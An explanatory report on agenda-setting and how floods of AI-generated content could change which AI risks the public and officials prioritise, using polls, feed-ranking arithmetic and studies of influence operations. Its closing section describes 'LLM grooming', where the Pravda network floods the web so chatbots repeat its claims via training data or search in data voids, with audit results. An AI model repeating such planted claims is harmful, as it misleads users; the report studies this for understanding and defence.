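# Agenda-setting by floods of AI-generated media and public priorities on AI risk

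## What is agenda-setting, and what could a flood of AI-generated media do to it?

Agenda-setting is the process by which the amount and prominence of media coverage affect how important an issue seems to the public. Researchers call this perceived importance salience and treat it as relative, so an issue gains salience when people rank it higher against other issues, whatever their opinion of it. Good Authority's *What is issue importance* notes that people have limited time and mental energy for politics, so issues compete for both. The political scientist Bernard Cohen described the effect in 1963, before it had a name, writing that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

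People can hold an opinion on an issue without treating it as a priority. For example, a voter can think AI is developing too fast and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), while the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led the list of issues that voters said mattered most (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

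If the volume of coverage influences what people treat as urgent, a flood of cheap AI-generated articles, pictures and video might change which AI risks and policies they want governments to deal with first. For this to affect policy, somebody would have to publish the content, real people see it or journalists take it up, the audience come to see the subject as more important, and officials respond. Researchers have studied these steps separately, mostly with older media, but few have directly tested the whole sequence with AI-generated content.

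### The Chapel Hill study

The founding study of agenda-setting, McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important during the 1968 US presidential campaign with what their news sources covered. McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the lists of registered voters in five precincts and interviewed only people who had not yet definitely decided how to vote, reasoning that they were the most open to campaign information. In 100 interviews between September 18 and October 6, voters named the two or three main things they thought the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying.

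Over nearly the same weeks, the researchers collected coverage from the nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. Coders sorted the voters' answers and the news items into the same 15 categories, including foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. They also separated major news items from minor ones by length and position. A television story, for example, was major if it ran at least 45 seconds or was one of the three lead stories.

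The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation between coverage of the main issues and voters' judgments of +0.967 for major items and +0.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect match. The list of issues was short, which makes a very high correlation easier to reach. The match was also much looser for some outlets than for others. For major items, the correlation was 0.96 with *The New York Times* and 0.30 with *Newsweek*.

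McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were simply following news about their own side. The candidates stressed different issues, with law and order making up 52% of the issue news about George Wallace's ticket and 23% of that about Hubert Humphrey's. Yet in 18 of 24 comparisons, the issue priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched all the news more closely than news about their preferred party.

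None of this shows which way the influence ran. Coverage may have taught voters which issues mattered, but editors may also have picked stories they knew would interest readers, and both groups may have been reacting to the same events, above all the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but argued that it was the most likely explanation, because few voters see a presidential campaign at first hand and because earlier studies had found a sharp gap between journalists' news values and those of their audiences. The first reason is persuasive for a presidential campaign but much less so for things people experience in daily life, such as rising prices. The study also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so it cannot show that any one reader's priorities changed.

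*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) later reviewed scores of studies and judged the evidence for agenda-setting mixed but favourable on the whole, especially for issues that do not touch most people directly, such as foreign policy and government scandal. McCombs and Shaw founded the field, which is a reason for some caution. One case in the review is hard to explain by events alone. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while crime statistics pointed to a fall in crime. Over two and a half years, concern about crime followed crime coverage in Texas newspapers, with a correlation of +0.70.

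Time-lag tests offer another check by comparing how well coverage predicts later public concern with how well concern predicts later coverage. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review that covers work on how the media and the public link issues together, reports that six of nine comparisons favoured the direction from media to public, two favoured the reverse, and one ran both ways. Events that affect both coverage and concern could still explain these results, so experiments, which control what people see, are a better guide to the direction of influence.

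### Three agendas and one survey question

Researchers distinguish the media agenda, the public agenda and the policy agenda, which are the issues ranked by the attention they get from the media, the public and officials, respectively. AI might rank high on the media agenda in a week when a company releases a new model, but stay far below inflation on the public agenda.

Influence among the media, public and policy agendas runs in several directions. Itzhak Yanovitsky's study of drunk driving, summarised by Weaver and colleagues, found that rising attention from two national newspapers and the Associated Press largely drove growth in federal spending and state laws between 1981 and 1984. When coverage faded after 1985, policy activity kept growing, but more slowly. In other cases, officials led and the news followed, or journalists and officials raised an issue together without first involving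 the public. A flood of content about AI could therefore reach the policy agenda without changing what most people care about.

The usual measure of the public agenda is the most-important-problem question, which the polling company Gallup words as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and the pollster sorts the answers into groups. The sorting matters for AI because an answer such as "AI is taking our jobs" could be counted under technology or under unemployment. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup put a similar question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries in 2025.

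The question measures salience imperfectly. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that an answer combines the importance *I* of an issue to a person with the degree *P* to which it is a problem, meaning the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. The strength of an "important problem" is the product *I × P*, and people name the issue with the largest product.

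Suppose a voter gives the economy an importance of 0.6 and AI an importance of 0.4, and the distances are 5 for the economy and 6 for AI. Multiplying importance by distance gives 3.0 for the economy and 2.4 for AI, so the voter names the economy. If inflation then eases and the economy's distance falls to 3, its product falls to 1.8. The voter now names AI, although nothing about AI or its coverage has changed. Wlezien's data are consistent with this. In Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, more people named economic problems when leading economic indicators worsened.

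Changing the question's wording helps only partly. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" produced very similar answers. Few people name global warming under the standard wording, but Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about it with a new version of the question. The standard wording may also undercount concern about AI risks that people expect in the future.

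### Which aspect of AI comes to mind

News outlets can report only a few aspects of any issue. Attribute agenda-setting is influence over which of those aspects seem important. Researchers call this the second level of agenda-setting. The first level is influence over which whole issues seem important, such as whether the public is more concerned about AI or inflation. At the second level, coverage can affect whether people think of job loss or loss of control of AI systems when they hear "AI". A run of stories about layoffs could therefore change what the public wants done about AI without changing how it ranks AI among its concerns.

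Evidence for this effect comes largely from elections. In a study of the 1994 race for mayor of Taipei, the candidate traits that three major newspapers emphasised became prominent in voters' images of the candidates. Whether voters judged those traits favourably depended more on their age, education and party than on the news. The evidence on AI covers what people publish but not what audiences come to think important. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), an analysis of public discourse about AI art from 2013 to 2025, traces the prominence of topics to a few highly visible events, including a 2018 art auction and the release of image generators after 2021. Those events produced far more talk about capability and spectacle than about artists' work.

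The aspect of an issue that the media emphasize can also raise or lower public concern about the whole issue. In Texas, public concern about crime followed most closely the stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person, with a correlation of +0.78. Before the 1990 German election, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of problems in the former East Germany but was very optimistic about them, and exposure to the paper was associated with less concern about those problems later. A flood of optimistic content about AI might likewise reduce worry about AI, even though it increases the amount of coverage.

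Salience may affect politics through priming, a change in the standards that people use to judge leaders. In 1986, Americans who answered a national survey after the Iran-Contra scandal broke gave foreign policy more weight in rating President Reagan than those who had answered before. Similarly, a voter who has seen many stories about chatbots harming children might give child safety more weight in judging a governor. However, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) reanalysed four supposed cases of priming, using surveys that interviewed the same people more than once, and found little evidence of it. Instead, coverage had taught some people where the parties stood, and many of them then adopted their own party's position. The evidence that salience changes political judgments is therefore weaker than the evidence that coverage changes salience.

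### How outlets influence one another

Content with a small audience can still affect the public agenda if journalists take up its subject. Intermedia agenda-setting is the influence of one outlet or platform on what others cover. In a 1982 experiment, Charles Whitney and Lee Becker had newspaper and television editors choose stories from a large file of wire-service news. The mix of subjects the editors chose resembled the mix in the file (a correlation of +0.62). When the file held equal numbers of stories on each subject, the editors' choices had no common pattern. The number of stories on each subject seems to have guided the editors, even though they believed in their own news judgment. However, the stories came from a trusted wire service, and editors may not defer to an anonymous website in the same way.

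Research on unreliable websites supports that doubt. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, analysed headlines about the candidates from 443 news sites in 2016 and 805 in 2020. High-credibility outlets led on more topics and for longer, and low-credibility sites never held a persistent lead, though the two groups interacted more in 2020. The method tracks which outlets moved first, which suggests influence but cannot prove it.

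Taken together, two studies suggest that fake-news sites could influence the mainstream media's agenda through partisan outlets, though neither tested AI-generated content. Vargo, Guo and Amazeen (2018), in *The agenda-setting power of fake news*, found that fake-news sites published more between 2014 and 2016 without gaining excessive power, but that partisan outlets appeared especially susceptible to their agendas in 2016. Other work by Vargo and Guo, which the University of Colorado Boulder publicised, found that partisan outlets had the strongest influence on the agendas of other media.

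### What makes a synthetic media flood

A synthetic media flood is a large volume of cheaply made, AI-generated text, images, audio or video that could change what gets attention. Nobody has to plan it, since thousands of unconnected people chasing advertising money could produce one. A saturation campaign is a deliberate effort to fill a channel to promote or bury a topic, and human writers can run one without AI.

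Cheap production removes one limit on coverage, the cost of making it, but selection still limits what people see. McCombs and Shaw noted that in 1968 a newspaper printed only about 15% of the material available to it on a given day, so editors chose what readers saw. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) describes how ranking systems and page design do much of that choosing on social platforms. Posts that nobody sees don't change the public agenda, so reach, the number of times real people see a piece of content, matters more than the number of pieces published.

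A flood also differs from misinformation because every item in it can be true. If thousands of accurate articles about data centres' electricity use meant that readers rarely came across one about the use of AI in attacks, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

A flood of AI-generated media could change people's priorities without changing their opinions. A reader could hold the same view of data centres before and after, yet mention electricity first when a pollster asks about AI. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) explain why in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*. In the standard account, agenda-setting works mainly through the attention an issue receives, and the information about it is secondary. They suggested that mere exposure may be enough, whereas framing, which changes how people interpret an issue, probably needs closer attention. A study in the same journal issue gave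 this conjecture mixed support. If it is right, even dull, repetitive content that persuades no one could change priorities.

Six AI risks will serve as examples: job loss, harm to children, misinformation, the electricity and land that data centres use, misuse of AI for attacks such as hacking, and loss of human control over AI systems. They differ in how much people can learn about them without the media. A household can see its electricity bill, and a worker may watch a colleague lose a job, but almost nobody can observe loss of control firsthand. If coverage matters most for issues outside people's own experience, as Weaver and colleagues concluded, a flood of AI-generated media could do the most to raise or lower the priority people give to risks they know only from the media.

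## Which AI risks do people now treat as important?

Most Americans worry about AI, but almost none name it as the country's most important problem. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 American adults by telephone to name the country's most important problem. Under 0.5% gave an answer that Gallup counted as "advancement of computers/technology". Between January and July, that category reached 1% only in April. In each of those months, at least a quarter of Americans named an economic problem, and at least a quarter named the government or poor leadership.

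Gallup may have counted some answers about AI in other categories, but the likeliest categories are also small. In July, 1% named unemployment or jobs, 1% named national security, and under 0.5% named children's needs. Even if all of those people had AI in mind, they would total only about 2% or 3%. Complaints about electricity bills are harder to separate out, because Gallup would probably count them under the cost of living, which 11% named.

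### Worry about AI

People answer very differently when pollsters ask about AI directly. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% said they were very concerned. More than nine in ten thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

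Other polls had similar results. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42% expected a negative one. Nearly two-thirds, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Some of these opinions have hardly changed during 2026. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said so in February. YouGov also found 63% in July, and the October report of 64% came from a survey in late September. These pollsters used different samples and answer options, so the match may be partly luck. When Quinnipiac University repeated its question about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% expected more harm,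 which was little changed since March.

Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. The question covered all technology, not just AI, and the rise could reflect what workers have seen at their own workplaces as well as what they have read.

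These polls are compatible with Gallup's open question despite the gap in results, because only the open question has people weigh AI against everything else on their minds.

### AI as an election issue

More people call AI important when pollsters include it in a list of election issues. In an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the Iran war (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In Gallup's October survey of registered voters, 30% called data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

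AI again came up rarely when people had to name an issue themselves. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July survey that asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. The economy led with 29%, and no answer about AI reached the 4% needed to appear in the published results.

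| Poll | Question | AI | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, July | Most important problem, in people's own words | Under 0.5% (computers and technology) | 28% (economic problems) |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | One issue candidates should talk about, in people's own words | Under 4% | 29% (economy) |
| AP-NORC, October, reported by EconoTimes | Issues among the most important to their vote, from a list | 35% | 85% (economy) |
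| Gallup, October, reported by EconoTimes | Issues extremely important to their vote, from a list | 30% (data-centre construction) | 47% (Iran) |

The format of the question explains much of the difference, but the high figures are still somewhat informative. About a third of Americans say AI matters to their vote when someone raises it, though few raise it themselves. A flood of AI-generated content could in principle raise it too, but it is unclear whether it would do so as effectively as a pollster who has a person's full attention.

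Polls around the midterms did not show that AI had become a leading issue. In October, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

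In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centres, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. Staff who believe that voters care little about AI have less reason to put it on the policy agenda, even if voters tell pollsters they are worried about it.

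These polls measure only American opinion, and people elsewhere may rank AI differently. Axios reported that in Gallup's 2025 survey of 107 countries, the economy ranked as the most important problem worldwide, though not in the United States.

### Which AI risks worry people most

Pollsters tend to ask about AI risks singly or in pairs, so any overall ranking has to be pieced together from separate polls. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a poll from early 2026 in which 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. More than half therefore put an electricity problem first. The order depends partly on the answers offered, and combining the two electricity answers or adding loss of control could have changed the results.

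Opposition to data centres is also strong. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported it. Residents can see a building site for themselves, though campaigns may also have drawn attention to the issue.

People's priorities for government action on AI seem to differ from their personal worries. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed on both, but they were further apart on limiting environmental harm, the goal closest to the dispute over data centres. People may be bothered most by AI's effect on their electricity bills today, but see keeping AI under human control as more of a job for the national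 government.

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

These results only partly fit the idea that people depend on the media most for issues outside their own experience. Electricity costs, which households can observe, ranked high in the early 2026 poll, as that idea would predict for a time before coverage had made other risks prominent. But 73% are concerned about AI threatening human survival, which nobody has experienced, so their concern must come from other sources, such as news, films, conversation or the warnings of AI researchers. Polls taken at a single moment cannot separate these influences.

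Americans differ more by party on how serious AI's risks are than on which risks the government should address. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties' supporters may follow different news or judge the same news differently.

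Properly comparing the public's ranking of AI risks with the media's would require the Chapel Hill method, which is difficult to apply to scattered poll questions. Pollsters may also follow the news when they choose what to ask. Quinnipiac University's announcement of the 73% result, for example, opened with recent warnings about rogue AI agents. If a flood of content turned one AI risk into news, pollsters might start asking about it and report concern that was already high. The risk would then look like a new public priority even though the public's priorities hadn't changed.

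### After the outages of autumn 2026

The newest polls followed a series of computer failures and online disruptions. In late November, YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% of Americans were worried about major cyberattacks on the country's computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, published on November 24, 46% of voters thought the failures were no coincidence.

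These figures show concern about cyberattacks, not concern about AI. A person who thinks AI helped cause the outages might come to see AI as a more important problem. Another who blames a foreign government might name national security, and a third might want airlines and banks to buy better computers. The outages could therefore make several issues more salient, depending on which explanation people hear most often. Through attribute agenda-setting, a large volume of content linking the outages to AI, or denying any link, could affect which issue people come to see as more important.

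### Why low salience leaves room for change

So few Americans name AI in response to Gallup's open-ended question that its share can hardly fall, but it could rise a lot, and other issues have risen quickly. Under 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East in February 2026, but 5% named it in March and 8% in April, before falling back to 3% in July. Immigration doubled from 10% in January to 20% in February and was down to 8% by May. Real events and heavy coverage probably arrived together in both cases, so these swings do not show what coverage can do alone, but they do show that a low figure in one month is a poor guide to the next month's.

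Wlezien's formula suggests why AI could rise, because extra importance counts for more when people are far from getting what they want. In the earlier example, raising AI's importance from 0.4 to 0.5 would add 0.6 to its product and bring it level with the economy. For an issue with a distance of 2 instead of 6, the same increase would add only 0.2. Widespread worry about the pace of AI suggests that many people are far from getting what they want. However, Gallup's results suggest that few of them are as close to naming AI as the voter in the example, so a small gain in importance might not show up in the open question.

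Answers to the listed questions could move in either direction. The 35% who counted AI among the most important issues for their vote could shrink if other subjects filled their news, or if a flood of cheerful content about AI made its problems seem less pressing. The order of the AI risks could also change while AI's overall rank stayed the same. Someone trying to draw attention to either electricity use or loss of control would find an audience that is already uneasy and has not settled on a single complaint.

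Party loyalty does little to keep these priorities stable. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among 12 issues, followed by the budget deficit at 33%. Labow reported that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Many people in Lenz's surveys adopted their party's position, but many Americans do not yet seem to have a party position on AI to adopt, so the media may have more influence over what they come to care about.

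The lack of a party divide could also keep AI's salience low. Candidates have little reason to campaign on an issue that gives neither party an advantage, so campaign reporters have fewer speeches and disputes about AI to cover. Public attention to AI would then depend more on content from outside the usual political news, including AI-generated content.

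## By what steps could a flood change which AI risks seem important?

The process by which a flood changes policy has seven steps: production, distribution, exposure, repetition, news pickup, public salience and official attention. It can stop at any step, but a flood can sometimes skip one, as when journalists cover a subject that few people saw online.

### Where the chain can break

Production is the step least likely to fail, since AI makes text, images and video cheap to produce. It is also the easiest to count, which can make a flood look more powerful than it is. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in many languages, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model. That is almost 10,000 articles a day. The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had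 fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Even if every site drew 1,000, the network would have only about 20 visitors for each new article.

Distribution fails when a platform's ranking system, a search engine or an editor doesn't select the content. Exposure can fail even when a platform records a view, because a person may scroll past a post in a fraction of a second and some recorded views come from software.

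Repetition matters because one sighting may do very little. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes a 2017 field experiment that used bots to control how many different sources of a hashtag each user saw. The results fit a threshold model, in which people adopt a hashtag once they have seen it from enough sources, better than a model in which each exposure works separately. If AI risks behave similarly, a flood that shows 10,000 people one post might achieve less than one that shows 2,000 people posts from five accounts. But using a hashtag is different from thinking an issue important, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how repetition affects priorities. A flood also has little time to work, since spikes of attention usually last a few hours or days, according to *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*.

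News coverage can spread a flood's message even when the flood itself has reached few people. Analysts use the breakout scale to rate how far an influence operation has spread, from one community on one platform up to mainstream media and high-profile people. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025) illustrates this spread with a Soviet operation that blamed the US army for creating AIDS. The story first appeared in an Indian newspaper in 1983. Two East German biologists supported it with a hoax paper in 1986, and a CBS broadcast brought it to an American audience in 1987. The story took four years and several human intermediaries to spread this far, but it did not need a large volume of material at the start.

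The reasons outlets follow one another are less clear. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (Yousuf, 2026) measured how closely 18 national outlets in six countries followed four leading American and British ones in covering two wars and two climate summits. Only one of the nine relationships it tested was supported, which was that outlets that relied more on news agencies published sooner after the leaders did. The study left open whether agency copy also determined which subjects they covered. This suggests that a story from a flood could spread quickly if a news agency carried it, but getting an agency to carry it is the hard part. Experiments with real outlets can test news pickup more directly.

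Even heavy coverage of a risk may not change how important the public thinks it is if prices or a war matter more to people. Officials may see a risk rise in the polls and still do nothing, because they don't expect to lose votes by ignoring it.

### Posts, views and one news story

A flood can lose much of its effect between posting and viewing. Suppose a platform carries posts about four AI risks: job loss, harm to children, electricity use and loss of control. Each risk gets 250 posts a day and each post gets 1,000 views, so each risk gets 250,000 views, a quarter of the total. A flood then adds 9,000 posts a day about electricity use, which get 10 views each. Electricity use now accounts for 92.5% of posts but only about 31% of views.

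Electricity use now accounts for 9,250 of the 10,000 posts, or 92.5%. But the flood has added only 90,000 views, so electricity's share of views has risen from 25% to 31%. If one news story about electricity use then gets a million views, its share of views rises to 64%.

| Scenario | Electricity's share of posts | Electricity's share of views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the flood | 25% | 25% |
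| Flood of 9,000 posts | 92.5% | 31% |
| News story without the flood | 25% | 62.5% |
| Flood and news story | 92.5% | 64% |
| Flood in which nine posts get 100,000 views each | 92.5% | 62% |

If *x* is the number of added views divided by the number of views before the flood, electricity's new share of views is (0.25 + *x*) / (1 + *x*). The number of posts affects this share only through *x*. For electricity to reach half of all views, *x* must be 0.5, which means 500,000 extra views. That would take 50,000 posts at 10 views each, or 500 posts that each drew as many views as an ordinary post.

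Reach and news pickup therefore matter more than volume. The flood adds less than two percentage points to the effect of the news story alone, so it could change the shares mainly by causing the story. An analyst who saw electricity's share reach 64% and credited the flood would be wrong if journalists had planned the story anyway.

These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of 10 views a post. That assumption is plausible for obscure websites, since each Pravda article gets roughly 20 visitors, but some AI-generated posts do much better. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that rely on automated posting. In one month, the accounts published over 43,000 posts, mostly AI-made, which drew 4.5 billion views. That averages about 105,000 views a post, though a few hits may account for much of the total. If the posts in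 the example got the ordinary 1,000 views each, electricity's share of views would equal its share of posts, 92.5%.

### What decides how many people see a post

On most large platforms, a recommendation system chooses what each user sees. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its system's code, so outsiders can follow the process. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. Each time a user opens the "For You" feed, the system collects about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. A simple model narrows the pool, and a larger one predicts how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to each remaining post. A post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, *S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of reaction *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. In 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5,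 a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

Suppose a careful post about AI and jobs has a 1% chance of a reply, a 2% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like. With X's earlier weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, it scores 0.135 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.205. A striking AI-made picture of a robot has a 0.2% chance of a reply, a 4% chance of a repost and a 25% chance of a like, so it scores 0.192 and ranks lower. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5.0. If the other weights had stayed the same, the careful post would score 0.12 and the picture 0.175, so the picture would rank higher. A platform can therefore change which AI risks people see even if nobody publishes more posts.

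On an algorithmic feed, an account's reach depends more on ranking than on followers. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that 20% of posts in the "For You" feed came from accounts the user followed, so a new account with no followers has a chance of reaching a large audience. On a chronological feed, an account that posts constantly can fill its followers' screens but reaches nobody else without reposts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that, without algorithmic curation, users' engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly across the accounts they already follow.

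In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to show fewer posts from Pages, the accounts that organisations and publishers run. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that this immediately changed the fraction of political posts in users' feeds by a large and lasting amount, although the volume of political posts barely changed.

Volume still helps in that each extra post is another chance to be among the small fraction of posts that get most of the attention. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes creators who mass-produce AI content, hoping a few pieces will take off. In the example, if nine of the 9,000 flood posts got 100,000 views each, electricity's share of views would reach 62%, nearly as high as with the news story alone.

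Platforms differ in how much of this content they show users. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, the video-editing company Kapwing found that low-quality AI videos made up nearly 60% of those recommended to new accounts on TikTok and about 21% on YouTube Shorts. YouTube had also closed 16 channels, but only after they had drawn nearly five billion views.

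Advertisers can buy views on a platform, usually by auction, instead of earning them through engagement. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, the 90,000 views that the flood gained with 9,000 posts would cost $900, and a million views would cost $10,000. An organisation with money could do this instead of producing a flood, or use AI to make many versions of an advertisement and pay to spread only the most successful. But people may ignore an advertisement that they would have read as news, so a bought view may have less effect than a view of a news story.

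### Do views turn into salience?

The example treats a risk's share of views as if it measured how important the risk seems. The best test of this step is an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The final survey, which 4,965 of them completed, asked them to rank policy areas by priority, a nearly direct measure of salience.

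Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The 95% confidence interval was 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be very small. The algorithm showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media, which fits the idea that what people see affects what they prioritise.

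Leaving the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on people's priorities compared with staying on it. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because users began following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them afterwards. This may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which switched the algorithm off during the 2020 election, found no detectable effect on political attitudes. If a flood led people to follow new accounts, its effect on their priorities could also outlast it.

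The experiment supports the link from exposure to salience, but it is only partial evidence that a flood of content about AI would have the same effect. The algorithm changed both the subjects and the opinions people saw, so persuasion could explain some of the result. None of the reported priorities concerned AI. Even changing people's whole feed for seven weeks moved priorities by less than five points, so a flood that raised one risk's share of AI content from 25% to 31% would probably do much less.

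### Five routes to a change in priorities

The simplest way for a flood to make a risk seem important is to promote it, as in the example. This depends mainly on reaching many people, and it has the most effect when few have heard of the risk.

A flood can crowd out risks that it doesn't cover, so someone could use one to try to bury a risk without mentioning it. In the example, loss of control keeps its 250,000 views, but its share falls from 25% to 23% after the flood and to 12% after the news story. Whether people then care less about loss of control depends on how far attention to one risk comes at the expense of attention to another.

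Changing which aspect of AI comes to mind is probably easier than making AI as a whole seem more important. Suppose posts about AI risks get 2% of all views on a platform, and a flood raises the share for posts about AI's electricity use from 0.5% of all views to about 0.7%. That is nowhere near enough to rival inflation or a war, but it clearly makes electricity use the most viewed AI risk. A flood could therefore change how people finish the sentence "AI is a problem because..." while hardly any more of them name AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

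A flood can also make a view look widely shared. Astroturfing, the presentation of organised or paid advocacy as spontaneous public opinion, has long relied on this. The number of posts can matter even when each has few views. A journalist who searches for posts about AI risks, or an official's assistant who counts comments, might find that 92.5% of them concern electricity use and conclude that the public cares about little else. Ordinary users may reach the same conclusion if they see the same demand from several accounts, and the threshold in the hashtag experiment could matter here. But people could come to believe that others are worried without changing their own priorities.

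The remaining route is through chatbots, which could deliver a flood's content to people who never see the original posts.

### What chatbots read

Material from the web can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through search. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, and patterns in that text affect what the models later produce. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks something and draw on the pages they find. A flood must enter a developer's training data months or years before it can affect answers that way, but it can affect answers through search if it appears in the results when the user asks.

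The Pravda network is the most studied attempt. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued that the network published for AI models rather than human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). People now call this tactic LLM grooming, after the large language models behind chatbots. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and found that they repeated the claims in about a third of answers.

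Later work found much less. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from computers in Manchester and Bern. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites, usually with some warning or alongside conflicting reports. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers concluded that the cause was data voids, subjects with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever exists. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it.

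That audit asked only 13 questions and could have missed a lot, but a far larger one supports the same conclusion. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) covers nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions about Ukraine. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news far more often.

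Results are much worse when researchers look only at data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) built its questions from claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Repeating a claim did not always mean endorsing it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers and Mistral in 48%. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating it as fact. These results differ greatly from Greene and Shapiro's but don't contradict them, because Greene and Shapiro sampled a broad set of questions, while GDI looked for the weakest spots.

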